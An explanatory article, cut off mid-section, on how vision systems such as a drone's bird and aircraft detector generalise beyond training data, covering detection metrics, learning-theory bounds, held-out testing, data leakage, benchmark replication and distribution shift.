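# How vision systems generalise to inputs they were not trained on, and how the gap is measured

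## How a drone's vision system is trained, tested and used

In machine learning, generalisation means how well a model performs on inputs outside its training data. It always matters for vision systems because a camera in use almost never records the same image twice. Many systems score almost perfectly on their training images but do noticeably worse in use. Researchers have studied this gap in everyday photographs, driving, wildlife cameras and drones. They measure it in several ways, including tests on images kept out of training, field trials and monitoring in operation.

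Much of this work concerns object detectors, which are models that take an image and return boxes, each with a class from a fixed list and a confidence score. Suppose a company trains a detector on images of aircraft, other drones, masts and wires, then installs it on a delivery drone with a forward camera. Its training accuracy, the share of correct outputs on the examples used to train it, is nearly 100 per cent. When a bird crosses the drone's path on an ordinary flight, the detector may return nothing, or it may return a box labelled "drone" with a high confidence score.

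A drone's camera matters for avoiding birds because the alternatives detect them too late or not at all. In the United States, an operator who wants to fly a drone beyond visual line of sight needs a waiver or exemption from the Federal Aviation Administration. According to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, the operator must show how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. GAO found that approved flights have mostly relied on ADS-B, a radio signal in which crewed aircraft broadcast their GPS position, but birds send no such signal. Short-range obstacle sensors do respond to birds. However, *Distant Bird Detection for Safe Drone Flight and Its Dataset*, by Fujii, Akita and Ukita, notes that the sensors on one popular drone reach only 20 metres, while an aggressive bird such as a hawk can fly at 50 metres per second or more. At 50 metres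 per second, the bird would cover those 20 metres in 0.4 seconds. Detecting it at 200 metres would give the drone four seconds, but at such distances a bird may be only ten pixels wide in the camera image.

### One frame, from lens to manoeuvre

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a camera system that finds other air traffic. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency wrote it with Daedalean, a Swiss maker of flight software. They intended the system for light aircraft, helicopters and air taxis, but the same processing steps also apply to small drones.

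The camera delivers a 12-megapixel colour image. Ordinary software masks out parts of the aircraft itself, brings the colour channels to a standard mean and spread, and cuts the picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. Each tile goes into a convolutional neural network, which passes small learned filters over the image in successive layers. For each candidate object, the network gives the position and size of a box, a confidence value for each class on the list, and one for "no object". In sample outputs from Cima and colleagues, one candidate is easy to act on, with 0.9 for fixed-wing aircraft, 0.05 for rotorcraft and 0.05 for no object. Another gets 0.4 for fixed-wing, 0.2 for rotorcraft, 0.1 for drone, 0.1 for "unknown" and 0.2 for no object. The system picks the class with the largest value and reports the object only if that value passes a threshold. It would report the second candidate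 as a fixed-wing aircraft at a threshold of 0.3, but would not report it at 0.5.

The delivery drone's list has no entry for birds, so the network can only label a bird as aircraft, drone, mast, wire or nothing.

The boxes then go to a tracker, which is also ordinary software. It opens a tentative track for each new detection, confirms the track once enough detections support it, extrapolates across frames where the network missed the object, and deletes tracks that lack support. The system outputs only confirmed tracks, each with a category, a relative position and a time to collision. Frame rate is important because a bird detected in only one frame is never reported to the flight computer. Fujii and colleagues got about six frames per second from their detector on a graphics processor, and a hawk flying at 50 metres per second covers more than eight metres between frames at that rate.

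A single camera also has trouble judging distance. *A dataset for multi-sensor drone detection* (2021) sorts its targets into distance bins, with "close" changing to "medium" at 1,000 metres for an aeroplane, 40 metres for a bird and 20 metres for a drone. At those distances, an aeroplane with a 21-metre wingspan, a bird with a 0.8-metre wingspan and a 0.4-metre drone each span about 0.02 radians of the view, so they look about the same size to a camera. If the tracker mistakes a bird for a drone, any distance it infers from the usual size of a drone will also be wrong. In AOPA's *Beyond bird strikes*, the developer of a bird-warning app for pilots gives the difficulty of judging distance with one camera as his reason for adding a second, since two views of the same bird fix its distance.

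The manoeuvre is the last stage. ViSafe, a camera-only system for small drones described in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI-Powered Vision System Helps Drones Navigate Safely*, uses control barrier functions for this stage, which are mathematical constraints that adjust the steering commands before the aircraft comes too close to another. They can only act on objects that the earlier stages have passed to them.

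### Training, and the division of the data

A drone's vision system is trained on images in which people have drawn a box round each object and named its class. The network processes a batch of these images, and a loss function reduces the mismatch between the network's boxes and the human ones to a single number, L. A backward pass through the network then computes the derivative ∂L/∂w for every weight w (the weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes). This derivative is the rate at which L would change if that weight alone moved slightly. The training program shifts each weight a small step in the direction that lowers L, then takes the next batch. A kind of object that appears in none of the training images has no effect on the weights.

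Developers divide their labelled images into three sets before training. They fit the weights on the training set and use the validation set to compare candidate models and choose settings such as the confidence threshold. They hold the test set out of both training and model selection so that they can use it to estimate performance on new data of the same kind. Cima and colleagues warn that a team that evaluates several models on the test set must control this carefully, or it loses the guarantee the test was meant to provide.

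Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, which makes it hard to decide where to divide footage between training and testing. *A2A-UAV* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 15 small drones filmed from another drone, keeps each continuous recording within one set, with 68 groups of recordings for training, 15 for validation and 26 for testing. AIcrowd's *Airborne Object Tracking Challenge*, which has more than 5.9 million images from aircraft-mounted cameras, goes further and never uses sequences from the same day for both training and testing.

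### Scoring a handful of detections

Researchers evaluate a detector by its precision and recall. Accuracy is unsuitable because it requires a count of correct negatives, and the patches of empty sky that a detector correctly ignores cannot be counted. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that are detected. A detection is correct if it has the right class and its box overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover.

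Suppose the test images contain five drones, and the detector returns five boxes with the label "drone". Ranked by confidence, they look like this:

| Confidence | What the box contains | IoU | Right at IoU 0.5? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | drone | 0.82 | yes | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | drone | 0.74 | yes | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | bird | 0 | no | 0.67 | 0.40 |
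| 0.60 | drone | 0.55 | yes | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | edge of a cloud | 0 | no | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector reports four boxes and correctly finds three of the five targets, so precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.60. Some papers report the complements of these measures. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports the share of targets missed and the share of detections that are false, which in this example would be 0.40 and 0.25. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases precision to 1.00 and reduces recall to 0.40.

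Average precision does not depend on one threshold. It averages the precision at each correct detection over all the real objects, counting zero for every object never found: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.55. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this figure over all classes, at a stated required overlap. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth the curve.

Average precision can depend mostly on the required overlap. At an IoU of 0.75, only the first box in the table still counts as correct, and average precision falls to 0.20. Average precision also drops for real detectors of small objects. The typical target in the ordinary colour images of Liang and colleagues is about 18 pixels square. A box of that size shifted 3 pixels both across and down overlaps the target by 15 × 15 = 225 pixels in a union of 423, an IoU of 0.53. One of their best detectors scores 0.685 at a required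 overlap of 0.5 and 0.175 at 0.75. A box three pixels off would still be a good warning, so much of that drop has little to do with avoiding collisions.

The bird in the table matters more. Removing it from the test images raises precision at the 0.5 threshold from 0.75 to 1.00, and average precision from 0.55 to 0.60, with no change to the detector. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) included birds in the training data as "hard negatives", lookalikes that the detector should learn to reject, but left them out of the validation set. Precision on that set therefore cannot show how often the detector mistakes a bird for a drone.

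### Two tasks, and what counts as unseen

A delivery drone has to detect a bird in order to avoid it, whereas a ground camera that guards an airport against intruding drones should not report the bird at all. Returning no detection is therefore an error for the drone but the correct output for the camera, so a benchmark for one task may be no use for the other.

Most of the public work that includes birds uses ground cameras. In *Sequence Models for Drone vs Bird Classification*, Akyon, Akagunduz and colleagues (2022) ran a drone tracker trained without negative labels, and it followed birds, planes and clouds as well as drones. They then trained classifiers to separate the drone tracks from the bird tracks. A classifier given single images reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 61.6 per cent on birds, while one given short sequences, which show wing movements,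 reached 94.1 per cent. The validation data held only 20 bird tracks, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the difference is large. *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation* (2025), an entry to a drone-versus-bird competition, still lists confusion between birds and drones as a major challenge, and in *SimD3*, Pandat, Muvva and colleagues (2026) add several bird species to their synthetic images as distractors.

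The AIcrowd avoidance benchmark scores detection only on the aircraft that flew planned encounters. Birds also appear in the footage and are labelled, but finding or missing them doesn't change a detector's score.

When Fujii and colleagues presented their public set of bird images filmed from drones in 2021, they knew of no other. Existing collections held close-ups for telling species apart, or footage from fixed cameras at a wind farm. Because wild birds seldom fly past when needed, the team asked a hawker to fly hawks in front of the drone, and added crows and other wild birds filmed in towns and countryside. The set has 34,467 labelled birds in 21,837 images, with 16,754 images for training and 5,083 for validation. Their best detector reached an mAP of about 72 on both these images and the wind-farm ones. Leaving out random colour changes, a standard training technique, raised the wind-farm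 score from 66.7 to 71.3 but lowered the drone score from 61.7 to 41.5. Extra training on backgrounds that resemble birds, such as leaves, made up the loss.

Kondo, Ukita and colleagues (2023), in *MVA2023 Small Object Detection Challenge for Spotting Birds*, extended the collection to 39,070 images with 137,121 birds and ran a competition on it. The entry with the highest average precision scored 77.6 on the public test images and 30.3 on the private ones. The organisers suspected that the two sets differed, but noted that any difference should be tiny because both came from the same period and place. They had also treated frames from the same video as independent and shuffled them. If near-duplicates of training frames ended up in the public test set, they alone could explain much of the gap, although this explanation is not in the paper. The next edition had 371,690 birds in 108,192 frames,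 and Kondo, Ukita and colleagues (2025), in *MVA 2025 Small Multi-Object Tracking for Spotting Birds Challenge*, kept each video within a single subset.

With data like these, "the detector had never seen that bird" can mean different things. If the training images include many hawks over rice fields, another hawk over a rice field is a new picture of a familiar kind of object. The same hawk against a snowy wood at dusk, or seen through a different lens, is a familiar kind of object in new conditions. The delivery drone's data contain only aircraft, drones, masts and wires, so any bird is an unknown object for its detector, meaning an object whose kind is absent from the detector's list of classes.

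However, an object can appear in the training images and still be unknown to the detector. Kondo and colleagues note that the annotators of the drone-versus-bird competition footage labelled the drones but not the wild birds. Training on such images pushes a detector to treat birds as background. That suits the ground camera but is a serious problem for the delivery drone, which needs to detect birds.

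A test measures how well a vision system handles only the kinds of novelty in the test images. Liang and colleagues' test recordings show the same 15 drones as their training recordings, at the same three sites on one university campus in Nanjing. A good score on them is evidence that a system can handle new images of familiar drones and places, but little evidence that it can handle other kinds of novelty, such as new drones or sites.

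### Splitting the gap in two

These cases fit into a simple piece of bookkeeping. A distribution is the probabilities with which different inputs and labels turn up in a given setting. Write E(train) for the error on the training examples, E(new) for the expected error on new data from the training distribution, and E(use) for the expected error in actual use. Then

E(use) − E(train) = [E(new) − E(train)] + [E(use) − E(new)]

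The left side is the deployment gap. The first bracket is the generalisation gap, which arises because the model was fitted to a finite sample. The second is the effect of distribution shift, meaning any difference between the distribution the training data came from and the one met in use. If a detector errs on 1 per cent of training images, 4 per cent of fresh images of the same kind and 15 per cent of images in service, the deployment gap is 14 percentage points, of which 3 are the generalisation gap and 11 are the effect of shift.

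The equation always holds because it only adds and subtracts E(new). It is useful because the two brackets need different remedies and measurements. More images from the same rice fields will usually shrink the first bracket but may not shrink the second. A held-out test estimates E(new), while estimating E(use) requires data from where the drone is used. Either bracket can be negative. For example, a drone trained over cluttered forest and used over open sea may make fewer errors in use than in its held-out test.

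Every term is an average, so rare events have little effect on it. If a bird appears in one frame out of a thousand and the detector misses every bird, the share of frames with an error rises by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

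## What training accuracy and a held-out test can show

Training accuracy is a biased estimate of how a detector will do on new images, because training adjusts the weights to raise it. Selection alone can produce a good score. Suppose 1,000 models each guess at random whether 100 pictures show a drone or an aircraft. A typical model gets about 50 right, but the best of the 1,000 usually gets about 66. On another 100 pictures, that model will get about 50. Training a neural network searches over far more than 1,000 candidates, so it can push the score much higher even when there is nothing to learn.

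Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, measured how far this can go. They used two standard collections of labelled photographs: CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes such as aeroplanes, birds and cats, and ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures in 1,000 classes. They replaced every training label with a random one, then trained ordinary image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, with the same settings as before. Random labels have no connection with the pictures, so a network can only get them right by memorising them. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with the usual techniques against overfitting switched off:

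| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | true | 100.0 | 85.75 |
| Inception (small version) | random | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (small version) | true | 100.0 | 76.07 |
| AlexNet (small version) | random | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain three-layer network | true | 100.0 | 52.39 |
| Plain three-layer network | random | 100.0 | 10.48 |

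Training accuracy is almost the same in every row, while test accuracy ranges from 10 per cent, no better than guessing, to 86 per cent. On ImageNet, a larger network got 95.2 per cent of the random training labels right. Networks even fitted random labels to images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, training accuracy stayed perfect and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

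The runs with true and random labels had the same architecture, number of weights and training algorithm, so none of these can explain good generalisation by itself. The techniques against overfitting cannot explain it by themselves either, because with true labels, switching off random cropping and the penalty on large weights lowered Inception's test accuracy only from 89.05 to 85.75 per cent. The experiment does not show how much a network memorises when the labels are true.

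### Capacity bounds

Classical learning theory tries to limit the generalisation gap from the training data alone, by counting the models that training could have returned. Call the list of possible models H and the number of models on it |H|, and suppose the n training images are independent draws from one distribution. For a single model fixed in advance, the chance that its training error is more than ε below its expected error is at most e^(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to at least one model on the list is at most |H| times as large. Setting |H|·e^(−2nε²) equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives a capacity bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

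E(new) ≤ E(train) + √[(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Training error is a reliable guide if the number of images is large compared with ln|H|, the logarithm of the number of models. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the general version, which also covers infinite lists of models. This version replaces ln|H| with capacity, a measure of how flexibly the models on the list can fit any possible labels. A guarantee that holds for every distribution exists only if capacity is finite, and it gets weaker as capacity grows.

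For deep networks, the bound is usually vacuous, meaning it is true but gives no information. The small Inception network has about 1.65 million weights. If each takes 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 53 million possible networks, and ln|H| is about 37 million. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the square root comes to about 19, so the bound only limits the error rate to 1,900 per cent. Reducing the margin to 10 percentage points would take about 1.8 billion images.

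Other classical measures also fail. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best model in a set can match random labels. Since these networks match random labels almost perfectly, their Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum and the resulting bound is again vacuous. Uniform stability measures how much the trained model can change when one training example changes. It doesn't depend on the labels, so it cannot separate the networks that generalised from those that only memorised. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, useful bounds need more information, such as the size of the weights or how far the trained network can be compressed.

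Label errors can also keep the generalisation gap from closing. If 3 per cent of all labels are wrong at random, even the best possible model will disagree with about 3 per cent of new labels. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a network that fits every training label has zero training error, so its generalisation gap is at least 3 points however many images it trains on.

### Why large networks generalise all the same

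Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still favour some solutions over others. His simplest example is a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power and a penalty on each term that grows with its power. This model fits a straight line when the data lie on one, and a curve through every point when the data are pure noise.

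The matching theorem replaces ln|H| in the capacity bound with ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the share of a total of 1 that the analyst gives to model h before seeing the data. Equal shares give the classical bound. If models with short descriptions get larger shares, a trained network that compresses into a small file gets a tight bound, however many weights it has. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that limits a network with millions of weights to 16.6 per cent error on CIFAR-10, with 95 per cent confidence. For the formula to give that figure with zero training error on 50,000 images, the network's description could take up only about 4,000 bits, compared with 53 million for the raw weights of the small Inception network. Wilson also reports that larger networks often compress better after training than smaller ones.

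The training algorithm may matter less to generalisation than many researchers assumed. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) analyse a network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn at random from all the settings that fit the training data perfectly. They assume that a smaller network, of width w and depth d, could also explain the data. The large network's error then shrinks roughly in proportion to wdWD/n, where n is the number of training examples. This is faster than its capacity would suggest, because the large network can reproduce the small one in a vast number of nearly equivalent ways, so settings that generalise well far outnumber those that fit the data but generalise badly. The theory is more complete for simpler models. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes proofs that, under explicit conditions on the data, linear regression can fit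 its training data perfectly and still predict almost as well as possible.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations that rest on the simplicity of individual models, because a model whose description is long in one code can have a short description in another. They therefore see the appeal to simplicity as an unargued assumption. Wilson's theorem partly answers this objection, because it limits the error of an individual network. However, it works for any shares fixed before training, including shares that favour complicated networks, so simplicity has no special role in the proof. The theorem also doesn't explain why networks trained on photographs are so compressible. Wilson's explanation is the empirical claim that both large networks and real-world data tend towards low complexity.

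These theories all concern new data from the training distribution, so they don't predict what a network will do with a kind of object missing from that distribution.

### The guarantee from a held-out test

A developer can avoid the problem of capacity by fixing one model first and then testing it on images that had no part in choosing it. In Wilson's theorem, this amounts to setting P(h) to 1 for that model, which makes the capacity term zero. The result is Hoeffding's bound. If E(test) is the error measured on n test images, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

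|E(test) − E(new)| ≤ √[ln(2/δ) / 2n]

The bound does not depend on the number of weights, so it is as tight for a network with a billion weights as for one with ten. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) also uses validation sets to derive tight guarantees for deep networks.

With 10,000 images and 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and the margin is √(3.69 / 20,000) = 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

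The bound depends on these assumptions:

- **Independent samples.** Whether the detector is right on one test image must carry no extra information about whether it is right on another.
- **Same distribution.** The test images must come from the same distribution as the new images that the claim is about.
- **Model fixed beforehand.** Nobody may use the test images to train the model, choose it or adjust its settings.

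The score must also be an average of separate results, each between 0 and 1, such as the share of frames that a detector handles correctly. Mean average precision does not meet this requirement, because it depends on how the detector ranks all its boxes across the whole test set. Developers can estimate the uncertainty in mean average precision by recomputing it on many random resamples of the test data.

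### Why 20,000 frames can be worth 80

Video breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose a test set has 20,000 frames from 40 flights, with 500 frames in each. If glare hides a distant drone in one frame, it probably hides it in the next frame too. Let ρ be the correlation between the results on two frames of the same flight, so that ρ is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if all the frames of a flight are right or wrong together. For N frames in flights of m frames each, the number of independent frames that would carry the same information about average accuracy is

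N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.5, this is 20,000 / 250.5, or about 80.

If the detector gets 95 per cent of the frames right, the usual approximate margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / n), which is 0.3 points when n is 20,000 and almost 5 points when n is 80. Even the larger figure is an approximation that assumes the flights are reasonably alike. Hoeffding's bound doesn't need that assumption because it covers the worst case, but the margin it guarantees is much wider, at 21 points when applied to the averages of the 40 independent flights.

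More frames from the same flights would hardly help. At this correlation, 40 flights are equivalent to at most 80 independent frames, however many frames are recorded, while the limit for 80 flights is 160. The drone dataset *LRDDv3* (2026) has 102,532 colour images from only 17 days of filming. If frames from the same day had a correlation of 0.5, the whole dataset would be equivalent to about 34 independent images. The true correlation is probably lower, since one day can include several flights and backgrounds, but the number of days still limits how much the images can show about new days.

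### When one flight is on both sides of the split

Correlation within the test set makes the score less certain. If test images are correlated with training images, the score is too high, a problem called leakage. Suppose a developer puts a random 20 per cent of video frames in the test set and the rest in the training set. The chance that the frames just before and after a test frame are both in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, so 96 per cent of test frames have at least one adjacent frame in the training set. A network that has memorised the adjacent frame can get the test frame right even if it cannot detect drones on a new flight.

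In VisDrone, a widely used collection of drone footage of cities, random splits put nearly identical views of one street in both training and validation, so a model can score well by memorising the background (*Beyond the Performance Illusion*, 2026). *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found leaked images both within and between collections, and showed that models memorise nearly identical pictures as well as exact copies.

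*E-Waste-Bench* (2026) measured how often similar pictures fall on both sides of a split, using a collection of pictures of discarded data-centre hardware. It computed a 64-bit fingerprint of each picture and grouped pictures whose fingerprints differed from that of a central picture by at most 6 bits. Under a random split, 75 per cent of test pictures had a member of their group in the training set. Keeping each group on one side of the split reduced the share to zero.

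Fingerprints are not enough for video, because two frames taken ten seconds apart can look different and still share the same light, camera and target. Developers can avoid this problem by assigning each whole flight to one side of the split, as Liang and colleagues did. If the drone will work at new sites, the developer should also assign each whole site to one side. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the same problem in two large driving collections, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose recordings revisit the same places in training and testing. When researchers separated the places, the scores of systems that draw road maps from camera images dropped significantly.

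Developers can combine these precautions. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* sampled frames at intervals to reduce near-copies, and took some of its validation footage from a different location, with a drone model absent from the training footage of the same collection. A split by flight or site still does not test other changes, such as a new dataset and camera. Some detectors in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* scored below 0.1 mAP after that change.

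### Using one test set many times

A test set also loses value if developers use it to choose between models. As with the 1,000 guessing models, some candidates will do well on those particular images by luck. If a team lists k models before the test, Hoeffding's bound still holds with 2k/δ in place of 2/δ. For 1,000 models and 10,000 images, the margin grows from 1.4 to 2.3 points. In practice, teams look at a score, change the model and test again, so their later models depend on the test images and the formula no longer applies. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the concern that researchers who compete on the same benchmark will gradually overfit to it.

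Experiments have found that choosing a model's settings by its test score inflates accuracy less than feared. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of settings, then picked the best once by validation score and once by test score. Choosing by test score inflated accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, and by 1.26 to 2.81 points on a language task with just 2,767 examples.

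The ranking of the networks hardly changed when all of them had this advantage. When only one network had it, that network overtook a rival in 18 of 40 cases. The experiment probably understates what a determined team could do, because Fregonara and colleagues chose all settings at random and never used one result to decide what to try next.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined that kind of repeated adjustment in more than 100 contests on the platform Kaggle. Entrants could check their progress on a public ranking many times, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the final result. Comparing the two rankings showed little evidence of substantial overfitting.

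### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

By 2018, researchers had used the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years. To find out whether their scores were still accurate, they needed new images collected by the same procedure. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) did this first for CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy was 4 to 10 percentage points lower on the new images. The new set closely matched the original even in its mix of subjects. For example, Arabian horses made up 1.14 per cent of the new set and 1.12 per cent of the original.

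In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues extended the work to ImageNet and tested a wider range of models. They drew 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and 10,000 new ImageNet pictures from those uploaded to the photo site Flickr at around the same time as the originals, and reused the original labelling instructions. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models stayed almost the same. The best CIFAR-10 model went from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent, and the best ImageNet model from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent.

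Chance cannot explain drops of this size, since the random error on 10,000 pictures is at most about one point. Overuse of the old test sets is also an unlikely cause. If it were the cause, newer models, which followed more years of tuning, should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the old test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that overuse could still have caused the same drop for every model, which would not show up in this comparison.

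Recht and colleagues concluded that the pictures in their new ImageNet test were slightly harder than the originals. ImageNet's makers had shown candidate pictures to paid online workers and kept those that most workers accepted as examples of the class. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new test. All three contained correctly labelled pictures from the same source, but they differed in how often workers had accepted the pictures. When the average acceptance rate was 73 per cent, accuracy was 11.8 percentage points lower than on the original test. At 85 per cent it was 3.2 points lower, and at 93 per cent it was 2.1 points higher.

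The large drop occurred on the version designed to match the original, whose pictures had an acceptance rate of 71 per cent in the same experiment. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. With only about ten workers per picture, some unclear pictures got high acceptance rates by luck. This happened more often among the new pictures, which came from an unfiltered pool, than among the originals, which ImageNet's makers had already filtered. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each picture, the average acceptance rate was 85.2 per cent for the originals and 80.7 per cent for the new ones. After they corrected for the flaw, 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

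Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, point to a different cause. Many pictures show several objects, but the standard score accepts only one label. By their count, 48 per cent of the new pictures have more than one valid label, compared with 16 per cent of the originals. Across 315 models, the drop was 6 to 14 points with the standard score, but 0 to 6 points with a score that accounts for all valid labels. The difference between 48 and 16 per cent may be partly an artefact, because the two figures come from separate labelling projects. An earlier check of 1,000 pictures from each set, which Anzaku and colleagues cite, found 34.4 per cent for the new pictures and 30.0 per cent for the originals.

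The cause is still in dispute, but all these explanations involve the way people chose, labelled or scored the pictures. If a careful attempt to copy a test set can change accuracy by almost 12 points, the assumption of a single distribution is easy to break. A drone company could break it just by using stricter annotators who throw out more blurred images. The rankings were stable, however, so a test can be good evidence that one detector is better than another on similar images, even if it is poor evidence of how often either will fail.

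### The claim that a good score supports

Suppose the delivery company finalises its detector, then runs it for the first time on a test set of 10,000 independent images, and it handles 96 per cent of them correctly. The company can then claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that this detector will correctly handle between 94.6 and 97.4 per cent of new images from the same distribution. The same distribution means the same mix of sites, weather, cameras and objects, with people choosing and labelling the images in the same way. Because the score is an average, it gives almost no information about a failure that affects one image in 10,000.

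The company cannot claim that the detector will respond correctly to a bird, because the test images contain none. A detector that finds every bird could get the same score on them as one that misses every bird.

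## How deployment data come to differ from training data

A working drone soon leaves the distribution that supplied its training and test images. Write x for an image and y for its correct labels. The distribution is then a joint probability P(x, y), which gives how often each pairing of image and labels turns up. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

A distribution shift can change any of four distributions. P(x) is how often each image occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the image. P(y) is how common each class is, and P(x|y) describes what objects of a given class look like on camera.

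Suppose the delivery company has now added "bird" to its detector's list of classes and retrained it on pictures of crows and gulls, all taken over open fields on summer days. The drone could still meet these changes:

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input shift | the images, but not the right label for a given image | the drone flies at dusk, when birds are dark shapes on a dim sky |
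| Class-frequency shift | how common each class is, but not what it looks like | migration season brings many more birds per drone |
| Labelling-rule shift | the right label for a given image | new annotators draw one box round a flock, where the old ones boxed each bird |
| Context shift | the surroundings, size or crowding of the objects | birds fly in front of buildings |
| New kinds of object | something with zero probability in training now occurs | a heron, which nobody photographed for the training set, crosses the drone's path |

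The heron is a new kind of object within a known class. For the company's original detector, which had no bird class, every bird belonged to a new class.

Researchers use many names for these shifts. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) proposed standard names, with "covariate shift" for the first kind, "prior probability shift" for the second and "concept shift" for the third. The paper uses covariate shift only for problems where the input causes the label, as when a customer's behaviour determines whether a payment is fraud. It uses prior probability shift only for problems where the class causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Camera data fit both descriptions, because a bird in front of the lens causes the pixels and an annotator then chooses the label by looking at them.

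The kinds of shift also overlap. A ten-pixel blob could be a bird or a distant drone. When thousands of migrating birds arrive, the same blob is more likely to be a bird, so a change in P(y) also changes P(y|x). Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases where both factors of the joint distribution change, because they considered them rarer than the others and too hard to solve. For a drone, such cases may be normal. A company that moves its service from farmland in June to a harbour in October changes the light, the species and the backgrounds at once.

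Unlabelled images alone cannot show which kind of shift has happened. Tasche (2023) points out that different joint distributions of inputs and labels can produce the same distribution of inputs. If an airport camera starts to record more small dark blobs, there may be more birds, or the usual number of drones may be flying further away. To tell which, someone has to label some of the new images or make an assumption about the kind of shift.

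Context has its own row because a detector has to separate objects from their background everywhere in the image. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) lists it among five causes of shift in object detection, along with changes in inputs, class frequencies, annotation and the network's internal features. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, one detector missed 12 per cent of drones in scenes with water, 22 per cent against sky, 64 per cent against buildings and 68 per cent in urban areas. Buildings were the background in 43 per cent of the training frames, so a shortage of examples does not explain the result for buildings.

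A large change in backgrounds can leave a detector's average miss rate almost unchanged. Between the training and test frames of that dataset, building scenes fell from 43 to 12 per cent and jungle scenes rose from 4 to 19 per cent. Weighting the detector's miss rate for each background by either the training or the test mix gives an average of about 55 per cent, mainly because the detector misses drones nearly as often in jungle scenes (58 per cent) as in front of buildings.

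### When birds outnumber drones

Take a ground camera that guards an airport. Its detector finds 95 per cent of drones and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of birds. If k birds pass for every drone, its precision is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01k)

Suppose a drone detector has 95 per cent recall and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of birds. With equal numbers of birds and drones, its precision is 99 per cent. With 100 birds per drone it is 49 per cent, and with 1,000 it is about 9 per cent, so ten of every eleven alarms are false, even though the model has not changed. For 99 per cent precision at the same recall with 1,000 birds per drone, the detector would have to raise false alarms on only about one bird in 100,000.

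The meaning of a confidence score changes too. Suppose that, with equal numbers of birds and drones, 90 per cent of the objects that score 0.9 for "drone" really are drones, which is odds of 9 to 1. If there are instead 1,000 birds per drone, the odds by Bayes' rule are 9 to 1,000, so fewer than 1 per cent of the objects with that score are drones. An operator who knows the new ratio can correct for it by raising the threshold, though this lowers recall.

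The calculation assumes that the birds look the same as before. But migration also brings other species and dense flocks, so the false-alarm rate of 1 per cent could change.

### Reweighting the training images

If only the inputs have shifted, a developer can estimate the error in use from the labelled images already in hand. The method is importance weighting, which counts each image in proportion to how much more common it is in use than in training:

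w(x) = P_use(x) / P_train(x)

E(use) = average over the training distribution of w(x) × error(x)

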